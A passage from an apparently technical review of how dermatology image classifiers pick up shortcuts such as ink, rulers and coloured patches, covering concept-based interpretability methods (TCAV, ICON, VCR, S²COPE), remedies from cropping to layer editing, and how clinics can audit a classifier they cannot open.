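Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random comparison images, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. They also suggest checking a vector by sorting other images by how closely they match it. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits in the pictures used to define "CEO". If a "ruler" vector ranked images with ink highest, a developer would know that the vector had captured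 more than rulers.

The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect. A ruler direction with a sensitivity of 0.001 for every melanoma photograph gets a score of 1, as does one with a sensitivity of 2. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could use the size of the sensitivities instead. The score is also uninformative in the last layer before the weighted sum, where the slopes are the final weights. These are the same for every photograph, so one vector can only score 0 or 1.

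### Represented but not used

A network can represent a ruler without using it to make its prediction. Early filters respond to any sharp edge, so a simple classifier, called a linear probe, can probably detect rulers from an early layer even if later layers discard that information. The probe's accuracy shows only that the information is available, though some researchers treat it as a measure of how important the concept is. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) were meant to fix this by also measuring how the output responds to the concept.

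A CAV can still be misleading when concepts are correlated. Suppose unit 1 responds only to rulers, unit 2 only to dark lesions, and the melanoma sum depends only on unit 2. In the example images, 80% of the lesions with rulers are dark, and 20% of those without. We can find a ruler direction by subtracting the average unit values of the images without rulers from those of the images with rulers. This gives (1, 0.6), or (0.86, 0.51) after scaling to length 1. Moving along this direction raises the melanoma sum at a rate of 0.51, so the network wrongly appears to use rulers in this test.

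A linear classifier would do better in this example because unit 1 separates the two groups perfectly. If unit 1 were noisy, the classifier would also use lesion darkness to recognise ruler images, and its direction would have the same fault.

Photographing the same lesions with and without a ruler could avoid the problem, but a developer who has those photographs can test the ruler's effect more directly by comparing the classifier's scores on each pair. Concept tests are more useful for features that are hard to add or remove, or for checking many features before choosing which ones to test with paired photographs.

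### Measuring several concepts together

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that these errors come from testing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, starts with two tables that have one row per image. The first, $H$, contains the unit values in one layer. The second, $C$, records which artefacts are in each image and what the diagnosis is. ICON looks for the weighted combination of units and the weighted combination of concepts that vary together most strongly:

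$$\max_{u,\,a}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\ Ca), \qquad \|u\| = \|a\| = 1$$

It subtracts this pattern from both tables, finds the next strongest, and stops when a new pattern adds very little. The importance of concept $k$ is the share of the layer's total variance that ICON credits to it across all the patterns $i$:

$$\text{Imp}(k) = \sum_i \frac{\|\gamma_i\|^2\,\Delta SS_{ik}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ describes how strongly pattern $i$ appears in each unit. $\Delta SS_{ik}$ is how much more of the pattern's variance concept $k$ explains after ICON has counted every concept with a larger weight in $a$. The importances and the unexplained share add up to 1.

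When concepts overlap, the variance credited to each depends on which is counted first. Suppose a pattern has a variance of 10. A lens mark alone explains 6, the diagnosis alone explains 4, and the two together explain 7. If the lens mark has the larger weight, it is counted first and gets 6, and the diagnosis gets 1. In the opposite order, the diagnosis gets 4 and the lens mark gets 3. No calculation can determine which concept should get the shared 3. ICON assigns it to the concept with the larger weight, which reduces false alarms but could hide a weak shortcut that is closely correlated with the diagnosis.

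#### The test on skin images

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on 24,536 dermoscopic images from the 2019 ISIC competition. They recorded seven artefacts already in the images: plasters, rulers, a second kind of ruler with a piano-like pattern, skin markings, reflections, white dots and red colour. They also added two artificial artefacts, a microscope lens mark and a timestamp, after excluding 795 images that already had a lens mark.

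They varied the strength of the shortcut by training ten VGG16 networks with the lens mark in different shares of the melanoma images, from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. No images of other diagnoses had the mark. They then tested each network on images with the same share of lens marks as in its training and on images with none. The difference in balanced accuracy grew from 0.2 percentage points for the 10% network to 7.0 points for the 90% network. Balanced accuracy here averages over nine diagnoses, so the change for melanoma could be much larger than 7 points. If the other eight diagnoses were unaffected, the share of melanomas diagnosed correctly would have changed by 63 points.

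The importance ICON assigned to the lens mark in the final layer rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks. These percentages are shares of the importance assigned to the nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, and leave out the unexplained part. The early layers represented the lens mark both in the clean network and in the network trained on data where 40% of melanomas had the mark. This representation disappeared in the clean network's later layers but remained up to the output in the other network. Comparing layers this way is a reasonable test of whether a network uses a feature or only represents it.

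Rane and colleagues also ran two tests for false alarms. In the first, they analysed the clean network with sets of images in which the lens mark appeared in 10% to 90% of melanomas. This network had never trained on lens marks, so the correct importance in its last two layers was approximately zero. In the second, they added timestamps to images with lens marks and analysed a network that had trained on lens marks but not on timestamps. "Difference of averages" in the table is a version of TCAV that finds the direction by subtraction, as in the ruler example.

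| Artefact the network never trained on | ICON | Linear probe | TCAV | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens mark | Below 1% | Up to 12% | High, no steady trend | High, no steady trend |
| Timestamp | Below 1% | Rose with the correlation | 0.5–11% | About 9% |

The linear probe assigned more importance to the lens mark as the mark's correlation with melanoma increased, although the network was the same each time. A clinic that analysed a classifier with its own photographs could therefore mistake a habit in how it takes them for a fault in the classifier.

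The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TCAV because it covers only the last two layers, where a score that counts positive and negative sensitivities can reveal very little. In earlier layers, however, the older methods also showed only subtle and inconsistent differences between the clean and affected networks.

In simulated images with known answers, ICON was more accurate than seven other methods in the two internal layers tested, with typical errors of 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. At the output, a standard regression method was slightly more accurate. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled images, a number that a dermatology department could realistically prepare.

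A test on brain scans provides some evidence that ICON can identify a shortcut that researchers did not insert. The researchers applied ICON to a network for detecting binge drinkers and found that it relied mainly on sex. When they trained a new network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They didn't run an equivalent check for the natural artefacts in skin images, so the skin results mainly show that ICON can measure a conspicuous mark added to the images.

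### Using another network to label the images

Labelling even 250 images by hand for dozens of concepts takes time, so some methods use a vision-language model, a network trained to place images and matching text close together in a shared space. The similarity between a photograph and the word "ruler" then serves as an approximate label for whether the photograph contains a ruler.

In 2024, Chanwoo Kim and colleagues built one of these models, MONET, for dermatology. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that researchers can use MONET's labels to look for concepts that correlate with a classifier's output or errors. This approach needs only images and the classifier's output for each one, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are private.

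A correlation with the output has the same weakness as Novoa's remark about rulers, because it can appear even if the classifier ignores them.

Janizek and colleagues try to avoid this by combining automatic labels with CAVs. Their method, visual concept ranking (VCR), is for large multimodal models, which accept text and images and answer in text. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the models in Lynch's test, are of this kind. VCR has four steps:

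1. OpenCLIP, a public vision-language model, measures how closely every image matches every word on a list. The list can contain the 20,000 most common English words as well as dermatology terms.
2. For each word, a linear regression predicts these values from the multimodal model's internal values. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, are the word's vector.
3. The program calculates how quickly the log-probability of the answer "malignant" changes along each vector, and averages the result over all the images.
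4. It repeats the process on random resamples of the images and keeps the words whose average effect differs significantly from zero, with a strict correction for the number of words tested.

Unlike a TCAV score, the average in step 3 includes the size of the effect. The significance test in step 4 is less convincing than it looks, because drawing more resamples from the same photographs lowers the p-values without adding evidence. A significant word therefore has a stable effect on these particular images, but the effect may be tiny.

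The researchers tested VCR on simple drawings in which they controlled the shortcuts. They trained models to associate one feature with a positive label and another with a negative label, then reversed the second association in the images used for the analysis. VCR correctly identified the second feature's effect as negative in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that relied only on correlations with the output. That method resembles the approach used with MONET. When the training images and the analysed images had similar associations, both methods worked, and the correlation method was often slightly more accurate.

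VCR couldn't reliably measure the effect of an object being on the left or right, or at the top or bottom, of an image. A heat map would be better for that kind of shortcut.

### Purple dots on light and dark skin

Several of the same researchers had earlier found that OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o was about equally accurate on light and dark skin when asked whether a lesion was malignant. When they added example images with diagnoses to the question, accuracy improved for dark skin and fell for light skin. Nobody outside OpenAI can run VCR on GPT-4o, so Janizek and colleagues looked for a public model that behaved the same way and found OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct.

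They applied VCR to photographs from DDI, the set of biopsied lesions used to compare accuracy across skin tones. The words "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) were among those that made the answer "malignant" more likely. But the images that best matched the vectors for these words mostly showed blue or purple surgical ink. At least one of the two words was significant for dark skin whether or not the question included example images, but for light skin only when it didn't include them.

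To test this directly, they used Google's Gemini 3 to generate pictures of light and dark skin without any lesions. They drew four purple dots of the same size and colour at random places on each picture, and asked the model about it with and without the dots. When they included example images in the question, these showed 4 malignant and 12 benign lesions, balanced between light and dark skin. The outcome was the change in the average log-probability of "malignant":

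$$\Delta = \overline{\log P}(\text{malignant} \mid \text{dots}) - \overline{\log P}(\text{malignant} \mid \text{no dots})$$

A change of 0.1 would multiply the probability of the answer by about 1.11, if the model treats "malignant" as a single unit of text.

| Question | Light skin (types I–II) | Dark skin (types V–VI) |
|---|---|---|
| Without example images | Dots raised the log-probability | Dots raised the log-probability |
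| With example images | The effect was lost | Dots raised the log-probability |

The pattern matched the prediction from VCR. It also shows that a multimodal model's dependence on ink can change with the question, even though its weights stay the same. A test of such a model would therefore need the exact prompt the clinic plans to use.

The experiment doesn't show how many diagnoses ink would change. None of the pictures contained a lesion, and an increase in the log-probability of "malignant" doesn't necessarily make it more likely than "benign", because the dots could have raised both. The cause of the difference between skin tones is also uncertain. Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may have been distributed differently across skin tones in the example images. They could test this by choosing examples with the same amount of ink for each skin tone.

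A second model, OpenFlamingo-4B, was less likely to answer "malignant" when the image matched the words "neck" or "hair". The best matches for "hair" were mostly pictures of scalps. When the researchers placed patches of light skin on generated pictures of faces or scalps, the model assigned "malignant" a significantly lower probability than when the patches were on plain skin. This could cause the model to miss melanomas on the head, although a lesion's location on the body can also be legitimate evidence.

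### Letting a language model propose the concepts

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, remove the word list as well. They train a language model that accepts images to describe each picture in short phrases, and then collect the phrases into a list of concepts. The training rewards a description $c$ of an image $x$ for matching that image better than the others in a batch:

$$R(c,x) = \log\frac{e^{\,t_c\cdot v_x/\tau}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\,t_c\cdot v_{x'}/\tau}}$$

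A separate vision-language model supplies $t_c$ for the text and $v_x$ for the image, and $\tau$ is a fixed setting. In a batch of 1,300 images, a phrase that matches all of them equally well scores $\ln(1/1300)$, or −7.2. A phrase that matches 10 equally well and the rest hardly at all scores about −2.3. The model that writes the descriptions then trains on pairs of them to make the higher-scoring one more likely. This favours details that distinguish some images from others, as artefacts often do.

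Xiang and colleagues trained the model on unlabelled pictures of plants and animals and then applied it, without further training, to 29,967 dermoscopic images from ISIC. Some images in this archive show the coloured patches that appear only next to benign lesions. The model had no list of artefacts, but its phrases included "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture".

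The researchers next used the phrases to find and remove training images with patches. They grouped similar phrases and kept the ten groups that best identified images from the collection known to have patches. The filter flagged any image that matched one of these groups closely enough. Of the flagged images, 95.5% came from that collection (precision), and the filter found 83.4% of the collection's images (recall).

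They removed all 6,463 flagged images and retrained a simple classifier on the rest. To measure the effect, they inserted a patch into malignant test images that each classifier had classified correctly. The patch made the original classifier label 74.9% of these images benign, compared with 59.9% for the retrained one.

This is an improvement, but the patch still reversed six out of ten correct diagnoses, perhaps partly because the filter missed some images. If the precision and recall describe the training set, about 1,200 of its roughly 7,400 patched images remained after filtering.

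The fall of 15 points may also have a cause unrelated to patches. At least 95% of the removed images were benign, so malignant lesions made up a larger share of the remaining training set. That alone could make the retrained classifier more likely to label any image malignant, with or without a patch. Removing the same number of benign images at random and retraining would show how much of the improvement came from the changed class balance.

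The classifier was also much simpler than an ordinary melanoma network. It was a logistic regression whose only inputs were scores for how closely an image matched each phrase. The experiment therefore shows that S²COPE can find an artefact in an archive, but not that it can determine whether an existing melanoma network uses that artefact.

### Shortcuts that nobody has listed

The three methods from 2026 differ most in what happens when an important shortcut is missing from the researchers' list. ICON can't name it. A large share of unexplained variance is of little use as a warning, because about 80% or more of the variance in the hidden layers was unexplained even in the clean network. That variance could come from an unlisted artefact, from ordinary details of the lesion, or from a listed concept that the network represents in a way a linear method can't capture.

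VCR does better because its word list is so long that nobody has to think of ink in advance. It detected the ink but gave it the wrong names, such as "tattoo", and a person had to look at the images to realise what that label referred to. A feature can also go unnoticed if OpenCLIP can't detect it or if no word on the list roughly describes it.

S²COPE can propose the widest range of concepts because it writes its own phrases. But the researchers already knew which images came from the collection with patches and used this information to choose the relevant phrases. Without that information, someone would have had to read the phrases and recognise the patches as a problem. Ranking phrases by how well they predict the diagnosis might also have exposed the patches, but genuine signs of melanoma would rank highly too.

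Both VCR and S²COPE rediscovered shortcuts that dermatology researchers had known about for years. This is good evidence that they can find conspicuous marks without being told to look for them, but neither study reports a completely new artefact in skin images. Because both methods depend on words, the subtle equipment differences suspected by Bissoto and colleagues would be harder to find.

The methods also need different kinds of access, which determines who can use them.

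| Method | Access to the classifier | Images and labels | Can it suggest an unlisted shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Weights, to calculate slopes | Examples with and without each concept | No |
| ICON | Internal values for each image | A few hundred images labelled for every concept | Only that something may be missing |
| VCR | Weights, to calculate slopes | Unlabelled images and a word list | Yes, if a word on the list is close enough |
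| MONET | Scores only | Unlabelled images and a list of concepts | Yes, but only as a correlation |
| S²COPE | None to propose concepts | Unlabelled images, plus group labels for the filter used on ISIC | Yes, in the images, but not whether the classifier uses it |

A developer could use S²COPE to propose phrases, add these to the word list for VCR, and run a paired test on the few that appear to affect the score. A clinic that receives only scores can't run TCAV, ICON or VCR, but the developer could let it run ICON by supplying the classifier's internal values for the clinic's own images, without sharing the weights.

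## Removing a shortcut once it is known

If a developer finds that ink or a sticker changes a classifier's scores, they can alter the photographs, the mix of training images, the training procedure or the finished network. Researchers have tried all four approaches on skin images, but they have mostly tested them on photographs from the same archive as the training images, where an effective remedy can appear to fail.

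### Why accuracy may fall when the remedy works

In the invented archive used earlier, 40% of melanomas and 5% of nevi have ink. Suppose that 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the nevi look suspicious, whether or not they have ink. One classifier ignores ink and labels every suspicious-looking lesion malignant. A second classifier combines appearance and ink in the way that best fits the archive. It labels the same lesions malignant, but also harmless-looking lesions with ink, because the likelihood ratio of 8 for ink outweighs the ratio of 0.25 for a harmless appearance.

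| | Archive | Clinic that inks half of all lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ink: sensitivity | 88% | 90% |
| Uses ink: specificity | 76% | 40% |
| Ignores ink: sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Ignores ink: specificity | 80% | 80% |

Removing the shortcut lowers balanced accuracy from 82% to 80% on the archive but raises it from 65% to 80% at the clinic. A developer who keeps whichever network does best on the archive would therefore keep the one with the shortcut.

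A lower score doesn't prove that a remedy worked either, because the remedy can also damage the classifier's ability to judge the lesion. Better evidence is that accuracy doesn't fall on images without the artefact, that the artefact changes fewer answers in a paired test, and that the classifier does better on photographs from another hospital.

### Changing the photographs

Cropping the image to the lesion is the simplest remedy. In the surgical ink study, it raised specificity above the level measured on unmarked skin. It also removes unnoticed artefacts beside the lesion, but it discards the surrounding skin, which may contain real evidence such as sun damage.

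Removing a shortcut can lower a classifier's performance. When Bissoto and colleagues gave every image the same background, the AUC of networks trained on ISIC and tested on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy fell from 0.835 to 0.771. If the background had contained only patterns specific to the ISIC clinics, removing it should not have lowered the AUC on a different collection. The surrounding skin may hold real information, or the two collections may share some spurious associations. Poor outlines could also explain part of the drop, because the Atlas has no expert outlines of its lesions and a segmentation network had to draw them.

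Outlining a lesion automatically is difficult. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) tested a standard method, which separates dark pixels from light ones, on 2,332 images from HAM10000. Overlap, the area inside both the method's outline and the reference outline divided by the area inside either, averaged 0.55. It was below 0.1 in 6.8% of images, meaning the method had largely missed the lesion. Attia and Mukherjee expect the method to do worse on dark skin, where a lesion contrasts less with its surroundings.

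Cropping an image or replacing its background does not remove hair, gel bubbles or ruler marks that lie across the lesion. Software can paint over them, but this may erase real pigment, and the repair may itself become a clue. If the software paints out ink on 400 melanomas and 50 nevi, the unnaturally smooth patches it leaves have the same likelihood ratio of 8 that the ink had. Painting over random areas of the other images as well would weaken the link between smooth patches and melanoma.

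The developer also has to retrain the classifier on cleaned images. Suppose a clinic paints the ink out of its images but keeps a classifier trained on the original archive. Ink no longer causes false alarms, but its absence lowers every score, so the clinic misses some melanomas.

### Changing the mix of training images

Rebalancing leaves the photographs alone and changes how much each one counts. In the invented archive, the developer could count each inked nevus eight times and each unmarked nevus 0.63 times. Ink would then accompany 40% of both diagnoses, and the initial slope for the ink weight would be

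$$\frac{400\times(-0.5) + 400\times 0.5}{2000} = 0$$

so training would no longer push the weight up. The drawback is that 50 nevi now count as 400, and a large network can simply memorise them. Rebalancing cannot work at all for the coloured patches in ISIC, because no melanoma has one and multiplying zero images by any number still gives zero.

Adding the artefact to more images avoids this problem. If the developer draws digital ink on a random half of the images in the archive, 70% of melanomas and 52.5% of nevi have ink, and the likelihood ratio for ink drops from 8 to 1.33. The absence of ink remains as strong a clue as before, since 30% of melanomas and 47.5% of nevi lack it, a ratio of 0.63. Drawing ink on 350 unmarked nevi instead would make ink equally common in both diagnoses. But digital ink would then appear only on nevi, and a network that could distinguish it from real ink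 would have a new shortcut.

Developers can also delete the affected images, although a concept-based filter that removed most patched images still left a classifier that patches often misled.

#### Repainting the skin around the lesion

CAMEO applies the same idea to the whole background. It adds copies of the training images that keep the lesion unchanged but replace everything around it with textured artificial skin, in tones from very light to very dark, so that the surroundings are less predictive of the diagnosis. It locates each lesion by combining two kinds of heat map from an existing classifier, after deleting any heat in the upper right corner, where rulers often appear in HAM10000.

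Attia and Mukherjee trained networks on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000, with and without repainted copies. They didn't insert a shortcut, so any dependence on the background came from the archive. Their test for that dependence was artificial, though, because they repainted the skin in 342 test images. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five training runs for the first two rows and from a single run for the others.

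| Training | Original test images | Same lesions on repainted skin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 74.5% |
| CAMEO | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| Random backgrounds that don't resemble skin | 83.0% | 81.6% |
| Training against the brightness of the image border | 83.3% | 73.4% |

In a separate test with 150 lesions and six skin tones, repainting the skin changed the ordinary network's answer in 19.8% of cases and CAMEO's in 5.4%. But CAMEO had trained on images repainted by the same program, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the artificial skin and its edges. Random backgrounds worked equally well, which suggests that the method does not depend on realistic skin tones. It does need some variety in the background. An earlier version that used one flat colour reached only 56.4% on repainted skin, probably because the network had learned to use that colour as a clue.

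The results on real photographs of dark skin were much less encouraging. The researchers tested 100 such images from the wider ISIC archive, excluding any in HAM10000, so most probably came from other hospitals. Accuracy was 64% with ordinary training and 66% with CAMEO, a difference of two images. An ordinary network trained on all 6,998 available images, without balancing the diagnoses, reached 82%. On the 63 photographs that most resembled the training data, CAMEO's AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.796 for the ordinary balanced network. These small samples provide no evidence that repainting helps patients with dark skin.

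### Penalising the use of a marked region

The remedies so far change what the network receives. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, instead change the loss that training reduces:

$$L = \sum_i \text{error}(p_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i - t_i|$$

The first sum is the usual prediction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, in which $\beta_i$ is how much a marked region of image $i$ contributes to the network's output and $t_i$ is how much it should contribute, which is 0 for a coloured patch. To calculate $\beta_i$, the program splits the values in every layer into a part that comes from the marked region and a part that comes from everything else.

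A simplified case shows why the choice of $\lambda$ matters. Suppose a patch adds $w$ to the melanoma sum, so that $\beta_i = w$ for every patched mole, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average score of these moles. Ordinary training keeps lowering $w$ because all the patched moles are benign. With the penalty, the slope of the loss for a negative $w$ is proportional to $\bar{p} - \lambda$, so $w$ stops falling when the average score reaches $\lambda$. If patched moles would average 0.30 on their own features, a $\lambda$ of 0.05 still allows a strong shortcut that lowers their average to 0.05, while any $\lambda$ of at least 0.30 keeps $w$ at zero.

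The researchers tested the method on the patches that occur naturally in ISIC, using 21,654 images and a VGG16 network. Software marked areas as patches if their colour differed from that of typical white skin, so it could also mark dark skin. The table gives AUCs averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
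| Ordinary, after deleting patched images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Older penalty based on gradients | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| New penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty scored only 0.01 higher than deleting the patched images. The older method reduced accuracy even on images without patches, probably because it made the network worse at using the lesion. However, the researchers could not try many settings for it because of memory limits.

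The second row also shows that a network that had never trained on a patched image did as well on the full test set as one that had. Patched moles may therefore be easy to recognise as benign for reasons other than the patch, such as the age of the patients. If so, higher accuracy on patched images is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. The test photographs also came from ISIC, so the experiment doesn't show how the remedy would perform at another hospital.

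#### Making the penalty harder to evade

Gradient penalties have the same weakness as gradient heat maps. In the earlier example, ink of strength $x$ adds $\min(1, 2x)$ to the melanoma sum. At $x = 0.9$ the slope is 0, so the model is not penalized for using the ink, even though the ink adds 1 to the sum.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient that occurs anywhere within a range of changes to the marked region:

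$$L = \text{error} + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|$$

Here $m$ is 1 for pixels in the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and $\xi$ is a change of at most $\epsilon$ to those pixels. In the ink example, a range of 0.5 would include $x = 0.45$, where the slope is 2, so the penalty would no longer be zero. Nobody can calculate this maximum exactly for a large network. One version of the method tries random changes and takes the worst, another searches for a bad one, and a third calculates an upper limit on the maximum.

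Ghitu and colleagues tested the method on the natural patches in ISIC and on skin images with a small square added to one corner as a shortcut. The square's colour matched the diagnosis during training but not in the test. They report the accuracy of the worst-performing group. For ISIC, the groups were benign images with patches, benign images without them, and malignant images.

| Training | ISIC, average of the groups | ISIC, worst group | Inserted squares, worst group |
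|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 51.7% | 48.4% |
| Older gradient penalty | 72.5% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Older penalty plus limits on how far the output may change | 83.3% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| New penalty, random changes | 87.3% | 78.2% | 69.5% |
| New penalty, upper limit | 85.4% | 71.5% | 78.1% |

These gains are much larger than those in the previous table, and they occurred with a natural shortcut as well as an inserted one. But the best version differed between the two datasets, and the networks were small, with three or four convolutional layers. The ISIC test images again came from the same archive as the training images. None of the ISIC groups contained malignant lesions with patches, so the result doesn't show whether a patch could still make a network miss a melanoma.

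To use the method, developers have to draw a mark around the artefact in at least some images. In tests with inserted squares, marks that were too large did the most harm because they also discouraged the network from using the lesion. The researchers advise drawing a few marks carefully rather than many carelessly.

### Training for the worst group

Another approach needs no marked regions, only a record of which images contain the artefact. Ordinary training reduces the average loss over all images, so a small group has little influence. In the invented archive, the 50 inked nevi are 2.5% of the images. If their average loss is 2.3 and everyone else's is 0.3, the overall average is 0.35, and the network looks good despite failing on nearly all of them. Worst-group training reduces the largest group average instead:

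$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. The inked nevi now determine the result until their loss falls to the level of another group. As with rebalancing, the method can't help if a group is empty, so it cannot teach a network to recognise melanomas with patches when the archive has none.

Bissoto and colleagues (2022) use this kind of training in *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*. They group training photographs by the exact set of artefacts in each, such as rulers alone or rulers with dark corners, and train the network to do better on the group where it performs worst. When the network classifies a new image, they also alter the image to suppress features from the background, so their method, too, gives up whatever real information the surrounding skin contains.

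### Training a network to forget artefacts

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tried a method called Learning Not to Learn. It adds seven small classifiers to the network, one for each type of artefact they had labelled by hand, such as hair or stickers. Each learns to detect its artefact from the network's internal values. Training then adjusts the early layers in the opposite direction, to make the artefacts harder to detect, while the main classifier continues to learn the diagnosis.

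To make the test severe, the researchers divided ISIC into training and test sets in which the links between artefacts and diagnoses were stronger than usual, and reversed those links in the test set. A network that relies on the links it learned in training should therefore do worse than guessing. They also tested on dermoscopic and clinical photographs from the Atlas, an outside collection. The table shows the AUCs for the one network design they trained both with and without the method.

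| Training | Reversed ISIC test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Identical backgrounds | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The method raised performance on the reversed test only from below chance to about chance. Training on ten times as many images, with a network labelling the artefacts, didn't help, and neither did applying the method to later layers. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that debiasing methods were not ready for use on skin lesions.

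That verdict fits the results on the reversed test better than those on the Atlas. A gain of almost 0.04 on the Atlas, whose dermoscopic images come from another source, is useful, and a real clinic is unlikely to reverse every association at once. Identical backgrounds, by contrast, produced the largest gain on the reversed test but a small loss on the Atlas. A developer who used only one of these tests would therefore choose a different remedy depending on the test.

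Later results with related methods are mixed. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) applied the idea to skin tone, using an algorithm's estimates for the ISIC images. It reports that one version improved performance on the Atlas clinical photographs by 14.8% over ordinary training. This improvement is larger than the one in 2020, but the estimated labels were often wrong, and better results on outside images don't show that the network had stopped using skin tone. In the CAMEO experiment, similar training against border brightness gave no advantage on repainted skin, though the researchers ran it only once.

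### Editing a finished network

Retraining a whole network can be expensive, and a clinic's supplier may want to fix one fault without changing anything else. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edit the weights of individual layers, using pairs of images that show the same mole with and without a coloured patch.

A layer multiplies its input values $k$ by its weights $W$ to produce an output $v = Wk$. For a patched image with input $k^*$, the edit should produce the output $v^*$ that the layer gives for the cleaned copy. The new weights are

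$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$$

where $C$ summarises how strongly each input is usually active, and the program adjusts $\Lambda$ until the output is close to $v^*$. Dividing by $C$ directs most of the change to inputs that are rarely active.

Suppose a layer has one input for dark pigment and one for patches, with weights (1, −4). For a dark mole with a patch, the inputs are (1, 1) and the layer outputs −3. For its cleaned copy, the inputs are (1, 0) and the output is 1. If pigment is usually active and patches are rare, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, the edit changes the weights to about (1.04, −0.04). The layer then outputs 1 for the patched mole, and its output for the cleaned copy rises only from 1 to 1.04.

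Earlier methods usually edited the last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues calculate which layer contributes most to the difference between the patched and cleaned images, edit that one, and repeat. They stop when the difference is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

They tested this on the natural patches in ISIC. To make the cleaned copies, they covered patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the same photograph. A-ClArC in the table is an earlier correction method that adds a module to the network to counteract the artefact.

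| Method | Cleaned images used | Overall accuracy | Images without patches | Images with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Retraining the last convolutional layer | 10 | 79.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% |
| Retraining the last convolutional layer | 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Editing one fixed layer | 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
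| Editing the layers chosen by the program | 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |

The accuracy gap between images with and without patches fell from 26 points to 1.5. Accuracy on images without patches barely changed, while accuracy on patched images fell by 25 points, as we would expect if the network had been relying on the patch to classify them. Almost any developer could prepare the ten cleaned photographs this required.

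Equal results in both columns may be the wrong target. If patched moles are easier to recognise, as the results of Rieger and colleagues suggest, a network without the shortcut should do somewhat better on them. A paired test would settle this, and adding patches to melanomas would show whether the edit also prevents missed cancers. All the photographs came from ISIC, so the effect of the edit at another hospital is unknown.

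### When another cue takes over

Suppose ink and rulers always appear together in an archive, so only the sum of their weights affects the classifier's scores there. If ordinary training gives each a weight of 1, a penalty on ink can change the weights to 0 for ink and 2 for rulers. The classifier then passes every test for ink and gives the same scores on the archive, but it relies on rulers twice as much.

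Real artefacts coincide less perfectly, but suppressing one still pushes the model towards using the others. While the model can use ink, its error on inked melanomas is small, so these images have little effect on its other weights during training. Once it cannot use ink, the error grows and the images affect those weights more. This strengthens the model's use of the pigment pattern, as the developer intended, but also its use of rulers, lighting and anything else that accompanies melanoma in the archive. Features that are easy to learn will again tend to gain weight first.

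Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it arises mainly when developers fail to identify all the shortcuts. They expect their method to work if the marks cover every shortcut. This condition is hard to meet for melanoma because a tint from a particular lamp covers the lesion as well as the skin, so marking all of it would penalise the classifier for using any part of the photograph. A developer who has removed the effect of ink should therefore repeat the paired tests for rulers, dark corners and colour, even if the classifier passed them before.

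## How a clinic can test a classifier it cannot open

A dermatologist who buys a classifier usually sees only its output, so they can't make a heat map, run most concept tests or retrain the network. But they can run a paired test, like the one in the surgical ink study, for any artefact that appears in the clinic's own photographs.

### Deciding what to test

A clinic can't test everything, so it needs a way to choose what to test. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts an engineering method for this purpose. The clinic first defines what the classifier is for and who could be harmed. It then maps every step between the patient's arrival and the decision to identify what could go wrong at each one. The map includes who takes the photograph, with which phone and lens, under what light, and whether a doctor has already marked the skin.

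Engineers often rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how harmful it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to notice, then multiply the three ratings.

| Possible failure | Harm | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink raises the scores of nevi | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| A ruler raises the scores of nevi | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| A new lamp lowers the scores of melanomas | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |

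This clinic should test the lamp first, even though ink is the better-known problem. Liu and colleagues warn that such ratings are hard to reproduce and that the list may be incomplete, so the products of the ratings are only a guide to the order of the tests.

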